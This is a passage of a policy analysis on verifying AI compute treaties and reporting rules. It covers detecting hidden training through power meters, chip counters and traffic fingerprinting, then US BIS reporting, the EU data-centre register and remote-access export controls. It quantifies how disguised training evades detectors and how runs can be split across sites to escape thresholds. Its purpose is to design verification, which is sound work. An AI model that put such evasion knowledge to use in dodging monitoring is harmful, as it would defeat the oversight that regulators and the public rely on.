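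Secret records are a harder problem because the operator still has them but will not show them. Scher and Thiergart warn that in some futures a government may consider the code and models in its data centres as sensitive as the location of its nuclear weapons. A presumption would force that government to choose between exposing the records and accepting the inference that it was cheating. Even an innocent government might well accept the inference. A military cluster could still qualify for an exemption on physical evidence, such as slow external connections or being switched off, and a treaty would do well to accept such evidence in place of logs. But a weapons laboratory that needs all its chips running fast on secret work can offer neither logs nor such physical evidence, and rivals would probably be unwise to exempt it.

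The strongest objection to the presumption is that violators can forge records. Honest operators lose files through neglect, while a government training a forbidden model knows exactly which weeks it has to explain and can assign people to write the explanation. If violators forged their logs well enough to have serious gaps only as often as honest operators, the 100 clusters flagged in the 1,000-cluster example would include half a violator on average. That is the same proportion as in a random sample, so the records would not help inspectors find violators.

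The presumption is therefore only as reliable as the checks on the operator's records. Inspectors could choose declared jobs at random and repeat parts of them, but Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need to develop tests for code and data designed to fool such a check. Inspectors could also interview staff, since a false log for 8,000 chips over six weeks requires several people to agree on what the chips were doing. How well interviews work depends on how many people are in on the deception and how well they lie. An operator that files its fingerprints daily has to forge each day's log before it knows which day the inspectors will ask about. This makes forgery harder, but not impossible for a government that planned it from the start.

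## Whether inspectors can tell training from other work

Forged logs would matter much less if inspectors could tell what a cluster was doing without reading them. Supporters of a capacity rule generally assume that this is too hard. If they are wrong, negotiators have less reason to write a treaty that ignores how chips are used, and the state in the dispute could answer future accusations by letting inspectors put meters on its 8,000 weather chips.

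Experiments in 2026 weakened that assumption. Researchers could usually recognise training on a single chip, even when they had tried to disguise it. But none of the experiments covered a working data centre with thousands of chips, and inspectors can't use the tested methods to find a cluster they don't know about.

### Declared runs and undeclared runs

A developer may declare a training run but understate its size, or not declare the run at all. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems. Outside experts wrote the study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, to help enforce the AI Act.

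To check the size of a declared run, a regulator can compare the developer's estimate based on its hardware with the one based on the model's design. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so Erben and colleagues would treat only a gap of more than about tenfold as implausible. The regulator could add a third estimate based on electricity use, but a developer who falsified all the figures consistently would still pass.

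The regulator could also ask the cloud company that rented out the chips for its billing records, which show the maximum possible size of the run. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and some developers have close ties to their cloud company or belong to the same corporate group.

When a run goes undeclared, the regulator has no figure to start from. Erben and colleagues say it must then identify who has access to large-scale computing power and make sure that none of them has put an undeclared model on the EU market. They suggest that cloud companies identify their largest customers and that the regulator map large clusters and their owners, using public reports, compulsory disclosures, chip sales and satellite images.

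The AI Act's threshold depends on use, but enforcing it still seems to require a list of hardware. An inspector who finds no training at ten sites can't conclude that the country did no undeclared training without also knowing that it has no other sites. If the state in the dispute kept 8,000 H100s in another city, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in under four days, and even a perfect test of the 12,000 declared chips would not detect that work.

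A national regulator could perhaps compile the list from the records of chip sellers and cloud companies, rather than from chip owners, and require declarations only from developers. Under a treaty between rival states, companies controlled by the inspected state would hold many of those records, so the treaty would probably have to require the state to provide the list.

### Recognising training from a chip's power supply

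In each step of training, a model processes some data, the chips calculate how every parameter should change, and then they update the parameters. Inference involves only the first stage. During the update, the chips move a lot of data but do little arithmetic, so their power use briefly dips. When thousands of chips train one model, they go through these stages together, so their power use peaks together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites an earlier study of cloud data centres, in which training left about 3 per cent headroom below the equipment's maximum power, while inference left about 21 per cent.

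Workload classification uses coarse measurements like these to decide what kind of job a chip is running. Three teams tested it on real chips in 2026, with both honest and deceptive operators:

- Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, read nine of the chips' own counters once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip.
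- Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200. They made 1,610 recordings of five seconds each, 680 of them of disguised training.
- Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe on one H200 for 23.4 hours. Kimpson's detector learned only what the declared work looked like and flagged anything else.

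| Test | Undisguised work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 98.2% classified correctly | 43–87% caught, for the hardest unfamiliar disguises |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% classified correctly | at least 99% caught for three disguises, 48–88% for a fourth |
| Kimpson | at least 99.9% of training flagged | at least 99.9% flagged |

Rahman and Tajdari's abstract gives 98.2 per cent as the figure for all their recordings, but their results section gives it as the figure without deception. Their hardest disguises were those of a hypothetical opponent who had studied an earlier version of the detector. After being trained on examples of a disguise, the detector identified it every time. It also identified at least 99.6 per cent of disguised training spread over several chips, even when it had not been trained on that disguise.

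Gargiulo and Kulp raised detection of their fourth disguise to at least 98 per cent by adding a rule that looks for the parameter update. Their disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent. With a 69 per cent slowdown, a violator would need more than three times as many chip-hours, which would make the hidden project larger and easier to find. A determined government might still accept the slowdown. It could also spend years on better disguises, and Kimpson did not test an operator who adapted to the detector.

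These methods differ most in the access they need. Nvidia chips already have the counters, which don't reveal the model or its data. But the operator's software reports the readings, so a state could send false ones. Rahman and Tajdari assume the readings can't be tampered with, which would require hardware that isn't available yet. False readings are less of a concern for a cloud company monitoring its customers, because the customers don't control the machines that report the readings.

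An external probe bypasses the operator's software, but inspectors have to install it next to the chips and guard it. The probe may also reveal more than whether a chip is training. Researchers have used physical traces to recover the designs of neural networks, so an operator would want strict limits on what the probe records and sends out.

### False alarms and faulty recordings

Kimpson's detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on one chip. At that rate, 8,000 chips would produce about 900 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is far too few to estimate a rate. Rahman and Tajdari's detector wrongly labelled 3 per cent of the 30-second periods without training. At that rate, it would make nearly 90 mistakes a day on each chip that did no training.

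Inspectors could ignore most false alarms by looking for a pattern across many chips, because a large training run occupies thousands of chips for days, while random errors would be scattered. But the errors may not be random. If a weather model looked like training, all 8,000 chips running it might set off the same false alarm.

A detector like Kimpson's also depends on inspectors recording the declared work properly. If they left out a declared job, the detector usually raised alarms almost constantly when that job ran, so they would notice the omission. In other cases it stopped detecting hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work, which can happen if an operator corrupts the recordings. Inspectors can test the detector by running known training, but Kimpson found that this exposes only some of the faults.

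### Metering a whole building

One meter on the building's power supply would be much easier to install than thousands of probes, and it would reveal less. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rise and fall in power, about once a second, that occurs when many chips train together. Their method needs only two readings a second. With an honest operator, it detected at least 96 per cent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false alarm rate of 1 per cent.

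The best disguise in the study hid training in up to 73 per cent of the five-minute periods, but over a whole day the method still detected at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise increased the computation needed to reach the same training result by 93 to 267 per cent.

However, all the power readings came from a computer model of a data centre. The method also works by detecting a regular cycle in power use, so other work with a similar cycle, perhaps including some weather simulations, can trigger it.

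Detecting training is also easier than measuring the amount of computation, which a FLOP limit requires. An operation's energy use depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, and a power meter cannot detect any of these. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the effect on Nvidia A100s. In the worst case, power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because hidden work may use a faster number format than the declared work. A schedule that they actually tested hid work equal to at least 41 per cent of capacity.

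When inspectors could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the operator accepted the tightest restrictions considered, the limit fell to 5.9 per cent. At full speed, the 8,000 disputed chips could perform 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. If the same fraction applied to them, inspectors could not rule out about 1.5 × 10²⁵ hidden operations. That is above the EU threshold and 15 times the level at which the draft treaty would ban training.

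### Fingerprinting the traffic

Inspectors could instead monitor the data that enters and leaves a building. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a gateway that all of this data must pass through. The gateway calculates a digital fingerprint of the data, like the ones an operator could file for its logs, and sends only the fingerprint to the verifier, while the operator keeps the data.

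Later the verifier picks some fingerprints at random. For each one, the operator must send the matching inputs and outputs to a secure facility, which repeats the work and checks that it produces the same fingerprint. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance of finding at least one in k checks is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks would find at least one false record about 96 per cent of the time, however many records there are in total.

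Neither side has to trust the other's processors. Optical splitters copy the light signals in the cables, so the operator can check that only fingerprints go to the verifier, and the verifier can check that the operator hasn't altered them. The gateway also overwrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages and sends everything out on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to any random numbers it needs.

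Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, though they think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, so their results are estimates. For a cluster of 100,000 chips serving customers, the verifier would have to store about 200 petabytes of fingerprints a year and the operator about 1,260 petabytes of data. Hard drives for the operator's share would cost around €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of such a data centre. These figures assume a separate fingerprint for every word fragment. Fingerprinting longer pieces of text would need much less storage. It would also protect the operator better, because a verifier could guess very short pieces by trying likely ones until the fingerprints matched.

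The design has serious limits. It assumes that data has no other way out of the building, which inspectors would have to establish separately. Some information could still leave inside a model's ordinary answers. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. The gateway is also meant to stop the results of hidden work from getting out, but it does not directly prevent the work, so a state could train a forbidden model and use it inside the same building.

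Network taps inside the cluster would show more of the work itself. Baker and colleagues describe taps that record data passing between servers, or even between individual chips. Each tap could keep only a sample, because the full data could fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less. Tapping individual chips would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. No one yet knows how to prove from such recordings that a cluster ran only the declared program.

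### Re-running declared work

Inspectors can also choose part of a declared job at random and repeat it on machines they trust. For training, they start from one saved copy of the model, repeat the steps that followed and compare the result with the next saved copy. For inference, they regenerate some of the answers. Re-running would suit a weather centre, although a limit on the bandwidth between groups of chips would not. Inspectors could start from one saved state of the simulated atmosphere and check that the program produces the next.

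Telling training from other work requires the operator's code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping these secret by using a small trusted cluster that both sides protect. The verifier would supply and secure the computers, while the operator would guard the room around them and control what information leaves it. The output might be only a yes or a no. The code and data would enter the verifier's machines, but the inspectors would not read them.

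Suppose the state had invented log entries to fill its six-week gap, about 12 per cent of the year. If inspectors picked 25 moments at random and re-ran the jobs logged for them, they would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one false entry. False entries hiding a run of 10²⁴ operations on all 8,000 chips would cover only about 1 per cent of the year, so inspectors would need around 300 checks for the same chance.

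Those numbers hold only if re-running a false entry always exposes it. A match shows that the declared program produces the declared result, but not that the operator's chips ran it at the logged time. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make false declarations harder, such as having operators process training data in a random order that the verifier can check. Researchers have tried few of these tests in practice, and nobody has proved that they are sufficient.

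Small rounding differences can also make an honestly reported result hard to reproduce exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch. This problem is shrinking. Cankaya and colleagues cite work showing that many inference systems already give identical results on the same hardware with the same settings, and DeepSeek has released software designed to do this at scale.

Even a perfect match shows only that the declared work took place. Inspectors would still have to account for the rest of the cluster's time, and the treaty would need a rule for missing records.

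### How ready the methods are

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Re-running declared work belongs mainly to the sensor layer. Each layer is meant to verify an agreement by itself, so the others can compensate if one fails.

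Baker and colleagues don't say when each layer will be ready, but they think the three based on people could start soonest. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need little new technology, although nobody knows how well they would work against a small, carefully chosen team. Large projects currently involve many people. OpenAI's GPT-4 paper names 287 contributors, and one of Google's Gemini papers names 1,254. Baker and colleagues warn that these numbers may fall as AI takes over more of the work.

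Taps and sensors could be added to existing chips, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until research makes substantial progress. Precise checks might require millions of devices, one for every chip. Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips were doing, but current ones are probably not secure enough to resist a government. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

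The study ranks workload classification below all six layers, as a supplement. An inspector who knows that a chip is training still doesn't know whether the training is allowed. For example, a weather centre that trained a small forecasting network would look like a violator until someone checked the size of the run. The later 2026 experiments make classification look more useful, but they don't change this objection.

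### What each side can infer

Supporters of a use rule can fairly say that inspectors no longer have to rely only on the operator's word. If inspectors know where the chips are and control the measuring equipment, hiding a large training run looks difficult and expensive. A national regulator is in an even better position if cloud companies cooperate, because those companies could start monitoring customers with counters already built into the chips. But the evidence doesn't support relying on a list of declared runs alone, since inspectors can only meter chips they have found.

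For the same reason, supporters of a capacity rule can still argue that counting has to come first. They can also point out that even the best result for power readings leaves too much computation hidden to enforce a low limit on training. But inspectors can sometimes check use. A weather centre that accepts meters and lets inspectors re-run its forecasts gives them evidence of how it uses its computers, and a treaty could reasonably give it lighter duties. The evidence favours a mixed rule, at least between rival states.

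Better meters won't settle every dispute about use. If the legal definition of training includes generating attempts for reinforcement learning, a detector that looks for parameter updates will miss that work, because generating attempts is inference and doesn't update parameters.

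## What reporting costs civilian users

Advocates of a use rule think that declaring a cluster that never trains a large model is a heavy burden for a university or a weather centre. Supporters of a capacity rule say it mostly means filling in a form. Two schemes provide some evidence. The United States drafted a rule that would have made companies report both large training runs and large clusters, and the European Union requires data centres to report their energy use whatever they compute.

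### The American rule with two triggers

*Executive Order 14110*, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports on any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster would also have to report its existence, location and computing power.

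Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* quotes the order's definition of a reportable cluster: machines in a single data centre, with network links of over 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second "for training AI".

BIS, the department's export-control agency, sent a compulsory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The proposal kept the thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁰ but raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with 200-gigabit links would no longer have counted. It also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre. Machines in several buildings could therefore have counted as one cluster if the links between them were fast enough.

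Under the proposed rule, companies would have emailed BIS by the 15th of January, April, July and October, listing any large training runs or new clusters planned for the next six months. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from BIS, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer and 7 days to clarify anything unclear. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop filing. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024) adds that failing to report could have brought a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

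Nearly all the topics BIS listed for its questions concerned AI models: how the company trained them, who held their parameters, how it protected them and how they performed in safety tests. A weather centre that bought a big enough cluster would have triggered the rule because of its hardware, then received questions about AI models it didn't have. BIS could have added other questions, and presumably would have asked for the cluster's location and speed, since the order required both.

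BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". It expected them to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Split among 15 companies, that is 333 hours each, or about two months' work for one person.

### What "for AI training" meant

The words "for AI training" in the cluster trigger could describe either how to measure a cluster or what its owner uses it for. On the first reading, an owner adds up the chips' top speeds in the arithmetic that AI training uses, and a weather centre must report its cluster if the total is high enough. On the second, the weather centre can argue that its cluster has no capacity "for AI training" because nobody trains AI on it.

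The proposal's wording favours the measurement reading. It refers to a "theoretical maximum", which doesn't depend on what the chips are running, and it follows "for AI training" with "without sparsity". Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some multiplications by zero and doubles the advertised speed, so "without sparsity" only makes sense as an instruction about measurement. But BIS could have removed the doubt by saying that the trigger applied whatever the cluster's purpose.

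Even on the measurement reading, the threshold was uncertain. As Data Center Dynamics pointed out, the order did not say how long the numbers in each operation should be. At 16 bits, the threshold works out at

10²⁰ ÷ (989 × 10¹²) ≈ 101,000 H100s

At 8-bit precision, about 50,500 chips are enough to reach the reporting threshold. The proposal didn't specify a precision. Data Center Dynamics thought 16-bit was the most likely choice because AI companies usually quote speeds at that precision, but some developers, including DeepSeek, were by then training in 8-bit arithmetic.

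The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit measurement could have decided whether the rule applied to any company. Epoch AI, which keeps a public dataset of large clusters, describes 1,000 H100s as 1 per cent of the leading cluster at the end of 2024. That puts the leading cluster at about 100,000 H100s, which is just below the threshold at 16 bits and almost twice the threshold at 8 bits. The low end of the BIS estimate, zero companies, was therefore quite possible for the cluster trigger.

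### What the industry objected to

CCIA, a trade association for computer, internet and telecommunications companies, told BIS that the estimate of 333 hours "vastly underestimates" the work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed its members and reached a similar conclusion in *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024). Neither gave its own estimate, so the size of the error is unclear.

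The Chamber said the hours would come from a company's computing, modelling and safety-testing staff, the business teams that forecast customers' demand for computing, and the lawyers needed to coordinate them. Much of this work comes from the questions about models. A company that only had to list its clusters could leave out the modellers and safety testers, although it would still need the forecasts to report planned clusters. The industry's complaint is therefore mainly about the use-based half of the rule, and it gives little reason to think a plain hardware declaration would be expensive.

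The two groups asked for similar changes:

| Issue | BIS proposal | CCIA | Chamber of Commerce |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often to file | Every quarter | Once or twice a year | Once a year |
| Time to answer questions | 30 days | 60 days | No specific request |
| Clusters already reported | Unclear | A short confirmation that they still operate | Clarify whether companies must report them again |
| Secrecy | Confidential under existing law | Explicit exemption from public-records requests | The same |

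The proposal caused the confusion about existing clusters. According to its introduction, a company with no changes could send a simple notice. But the text of the rule allowed this only for a company with no regulated activities, so a company still running its cluster couldn't be sure that it qualified.

CCIA also wanted a safer way to submit reports than email, consistent guidance on measuring computing power, and a say in drafting the questionnaire. It thought the definition of training was too vague, so it wanted BIS to list the activities that companies need not report.

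The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, where Omaar warned that they might miss capable models and burden open-source projects. Later evidence supports the warning about missed models. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The burden on open-source projects is harder to see, since a project that can pay about $140 million for a run of 10²⁶ operations can probably pay for the report.

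### The rule's fate and the bills of 2026

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and BIS does not appear to have issued a final version of the rule. The cluster trigger therefore never became a regular reporting duty, and nobody knows how many hours reporting would actually have taken.

None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress in December 2026 appears to revive a reporting duty for people who merely own clusters. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the revised FRONTIER Act, and mentions no such duty. All three bills would have a new regulator in the Commerce Department evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous ones. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) likewise describes the SAFE AI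 Act's reporting duties as falling on "frontier labs".

In July the FRONTIER Act's duties also fell on developers. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the regulator could raise the bill's thresholds for computation, revenue and spending. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating hardware, because it would let the regulator limit the "inputs" that companies put into developing frontier models. The regulator could hardly enforce a limit on computing power without asking developers how much they have, but a weather centre would still have nothing to file.

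Two other proposals would require civilian owners to report because of their electricity and water use. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) describes a bill by Senator Mark Warner that would cover data centres drawing at least 25 megawatts, whether or not they run AI. Owners would report their water and electricity use, emissions and backup power, and the government would publish the reports. Owners could owe up to $50,000 a day for carelessly failing to report and up to $100,000 a day for doing so deliberately. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill that would require annual environmental reports from data centres above 50 megawatts that house AI equipment.

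Koopmanschap and Barten convert 1,000 H100-equivalents to roughly a megawatt. At that rate, a data centre full of AI chips would reach Warner's threshold with about 25,000 of them, a quarter of the number in the 2023 order. Neither bill appears to require a count of chips, but either would give a regulator a list of buildings worth asking about. King & Spalding think Warner's bill is unlikely to pass in this Congress, which ends in January.

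### How many clusters a threshold would catch

Nobody has published a reliable count of the world's AI clusters by size. Epoch AI's dataset leaves out most clusters below 1,000 H100s, and the facilities it has identified hold about 3 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier chips, or about 15 per cent. If each chip is as powerful as one H100, at most 30 of those facilities could exceed the 2023 order's threshold.

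The world total also implies that there are at most 200 clusters of 101,000 frontier chips. The true number must be lower, because many chips are in smaller clusters.

The table gives rough estimates based on two assumptions. The first is that AI cluster sizes follow a pattern often seen in city populations, where a cut-off ten times lower includes about ten times as many cities. The second is that every frontier chip is in a cluster of at least 16 chips.

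| Threshold in H100-equivalents | Most clusters possible | Estimated clusters | Share of chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101,000 (2023 order, at 16 bits) | 200 | 17 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 170 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 1,700 | 64% |
| 16 (MIRI draft treaty) | 1.3 million | 109,000 | 100% |

The estimates could easily be several times too high or too low. Many newer chips are faster than an H100, which would raise all the counts. A few companies may also hold more of the world's chips in giant sites than the pattern predicts, and high thresholds would then cover more than the table shows.

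The overall pattern is probably right, though. On these figures, about 1,700 declarations would cover nearly two thirds of the chips, and covering the rest would take more than 100,000 more. Most of the reporting burden on civilians therefore comes from small clusters. The case for including them is that a state could spread one forbidden run across many small sites, which would worry a treaty body much more than a national regulator.

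### Who the civilian owners are

Almost all owners of clusters with 101,000 H100-equivalents are cloud companies and AI developers. BIS defined "company" broadly enough to include universities and research centres, so they weren't exempt, but it didn't expect any of them to own a cluster that large.

Lower thresholds would cover national laboratories' supercomputers. These have traditionally simulated physical systems, such as aircraft in flight, car crashes, interacting molecules, weather, climate and earthquakes, according to R&D World. The U.S. Code defines exascale computing, the class of the most powerful scientific machines, as about 10¹⁸ operations per second or more. Laboratories usually quote 64-bit speeds, and an H100 is about 15 times slower at 64 bits than at 16 bits. An exascale machine built from H100s would therefore contain about 15,000 of them and perform roughly 1.5 × 10¹⁹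 operations per second at 16 bits. That is about a seventh of the 2023 order's threshold, but the machine would be well above a threshold of 10,000 H100-equivalents.

Most weather services and large university computing centres would have to report only under a lower threshold, perhaps around 1,000 H100-equivalents, depending on how many AI chips they have bought. Many forecasting machines still use ordinary processors, which most definitions of an AI chip exclude. A threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would extend reporting to individual university laboratories.

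Most civilian users don't own a cluster. A hospital that rents chips to analyse scans would have nothing to file under a capacity rule, because the cloud company declares the hardware and doesn't have to say who rents it. The cloud company might pass on some of the cost of reporting, but split among thousands of customers, each share would be tiny.

### Europe's energy register

The EU already has a reporting duty that mostly doesn't depend on what a data centre is used for. It applies to every data centre whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts, except sites that serve only defence or civil protection, according to EUDCA's *Energy Efficiency Directive*. Five hundred kilowatts is enough for roughly 500 H100-equivalents. The first reports, covering 2023, were due by 15 September 2024, and reports have since been due each May. Operators must file separately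 for each location under the EU regulation that sets out the details.

The form is fairly long. Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024) counts 24 data points in one of the regulation's annexes, including total energy use, water use and waste heat reuse. The public sees only totals and averages for each country and for the EU.

Most operators did not comply at first. About 770 data centres reported, roughly 36 per cent of those that should have, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Renewables represent 87% of energy consumption in EU data centres*. Only about one in six reported in Ireland and none did in Czechia, according to the Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe*. The foundation knew of no consequences for failing to report.

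Many of the reports that did arrive were incomplete. In Dutch filings that the Uptime Institute (2025) examined, 27 per cent of the data centres, with 48 per cent of the reported floor space, left out their energy use, the main thing the reporting was meant to collect. The regulator may not know how many reports to expect, since three estimates of the number of data centres in the Netherlands range from 184 to 289.

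Advocates of a use rule could cite these figures to argue that broad reporting duties produce incomplete lists. The worst effect for an AI treaty would be on inspections, because if two thirds of honest owners fail to file, an unlisted cluster is almost no evidence that its owner meant to hide it. A register of only the few dozen largest clusters would be much easier to complete, so a missing entry would be more suspicious.

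But the EU duty was new, breaches apparently went unpunished, and it required facts that many operators didn't have. Data centre companies often rent space to tenants who own the computers inside, and some tenants won't tell the company what they have installed. The Uptime Institute has proposed that the owners of the equipment report it themselves. A chip declaration should work the same way, because whoever bought the chips knows how many there are. It also requires only a few facts, which change less often than a building's electricity and water use.

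### Paperwork and inspections

At an assumed $100 an hour, the official estimate of 333 hours a year comes to $33,300. A company with 101,000 H100s at $30,000 each has spent about $3 billion on chips, so reporting would cost it about 0.001 per cent of that each year. Even if CCIA is right and the true figure is ten times higher, the annual cost would be only about 0.01 per cent. For a university laboratory with 24 H100s, $33,300 a year would be nearly 5 per cent of what it paid for its chips.

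The laboratory's form should be much shorter, though, if it only has to list its hardware. Suppose this takes only a week's work, or 40 hours, per cluster each year. Reporting would then take 68,000 hours a year for the 1,700 clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, and about 4.4 million hours, the equivalent of more than 2,000 full-time jobs, for the 109,000 clusters above the draft treaty's threshold.

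Inspections could cost far more than paperwork. If inspectors had to stop the 8,000 disputed weather chips for a single day, the lost computing time would be worth $384,000 at $2 per chip-hour, which is more than eleven years of paperwork at the official estimate. The centre might also miss a forecast, and the rental price doesn't include that loss. Under the draft treaty, the laboratory with 24 chips might have to move them to another building, which would disrupt its work more than filling out forms.

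Neither the American proposal nor the European duty shows what such inspections would cost. The US Defense Production Act, which BIS relied on, allows the government to inspect premises and property, but the proposal set out only emails and written answers. The European scheme also relies mainly on reports. Experience with the two supports the claim that declarations are cheap for large owners, but not the claim that a treaty's additional monitoring would be cheap too. Lighter inspection duties could therefore save civilian sites much more than an exemption from declaring.

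### Cheaper ways to report

Raising the threshold saves the most paperwork because it exempts small owners, who also bear the heaviest reporting burden relative to their budgets. Domestic regulators could reasonably start at 1,000 H100-equivalents or higher. Treaty drafters have less room to raise it, since a high threshold could let a developer split a training run among undeclared sites.

Annual filing would save less and could leave the regulator unaware of a cluster until long after it had completed a large run. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 101,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. A company that built such a cluster just after the annual deadline and reported it at the next one could have finished a run of that size eleven months before the regulator heard of the cluster. CCIA's 60 days to answer follow-up questions would be about twice as long as the run.

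Warner's bill avoids most of this problem. New data centres would report 180 days before they open and then once a year. An AI register could combine the same advance notice with CCIA's short confirmation for clusters that haven't changed. Owners would then have substantial work only when they bought, moved or scrapped a significant number of chips. A university might do that every few years. A large cloud company might do it every month, but it would need an inventory for its own purposes anyway.

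Drafters could also use separate forms, so that owners describe their hardware and only developers answer questions about models. Under the BIS proposal, both groups would have received the same list of topics. The regulator would lose no information by separating the forms, since a weather centre, for example, has no safety tests to describe.

Confidential handling addresses the harm from disclosure. The Defense Production Act already barred BIS from publishing the reports unless the president found that keeping them secret would harm national defence, and an explicit exemption from public-records requests would have been an easy reassurance to add. Secure submission matters at least as much, because a single file listing every large cluster in the country would be a valuable target for spies.

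Secrecy also makes a register harder to check. Researchers can't look for missing or false entries if they aren't allowed to read it, and Europe's published totals show which countries reported badly but not which companies. The Uptime Institute suggests identifying equipment owners and data centres by anonymous codes. Such codes may be enough for energy statistics, but inspectors looking for AI chips need the data centre's address.

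## What happens when one purpose is exempted

Lawmakers can also spare civilian users by exempting a harmless purpose. The United States did this in the BIS rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. Since 19 November 2026, suppliers have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that will provide a lot of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. They don't need one if those companies use the computing power for commercial recommender systems, which choose which products or videos to show each user.

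This rule requires suppliers to get a licence for a transaction instead of declaring a cluster. It also depends on who the customer is, so a French weather centre that runs only its own forecasts is unaffected. But it is in force, unlike the treaty proposals, and its drafters faced the same choices as the drafters of a declaration rule. They set a capacity threshold, exempted one use, and had to decide what happens when the use changes.

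### Renting chips instead of buying them

Before November, a Chinese company that could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent time on them in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Singapore-based Megaspeed International built data centres across South-East Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the capacity to Chinese technology companies. BIS had concluded in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export rules, and reaffirmed this in 2014. The law firm Wiley, which gives this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), considers that the new rule narrows the old position but does not entirely reverse it.

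The rule controls rental through the supply of chips. A supplier needs a licence when all of these conditions hold:

- The chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world.
- The data centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to the customers in question.
- The customers, or their ultimate parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.
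- The supplier has "knowledge" of this at the time of the transaction.

BIS will decide each application case by case. Building the chips into a foreign-made server does not avoid the requirement, according to Morrison Foerster.

In H100s, the threshold is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

At 40 per cent of peak speed, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would need about four months to match the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3 and 386 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. This number of chips is close to the roughly 1,000 H100-equivalents in *Keep the Future Human*, and far from the 16 in the MIRI draft and the 101,000 in the revoked executive order.

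BIS explains that this much computing power "can be used for training or running of advanced SI models" (SI is the administration's term for AI). The threshold therefore depends on what the chips could do, as it would under a capability-based declaration rule.

### Counting linked data centres

The capacity of linked data centres is added together, so two linked sites that each supply 500 H100s to a Chinese company exceed the threshold. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system.

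Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. Each operator is below the threshold, but together the 7,000 chips could perform 10²⁵ operations in about six weeks. If the company trained one model across all ten sites, its own software might link them, and the operators might not know because each sees only the 700 chips it rents out. The draft treaty's shared-workload test has the same weakness.

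It also matters whether each customer counts separately. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describe computing power for "companies". If all customers from the listed countries count together, two unrelated firms with 500 H100s each would put a data centre over the threshold. Morrison Foerster suggest that the industry comment on the threshold and on how to add up capacity. They also advise operators with several sites to consider separating the computing that serves these customers from the rest.

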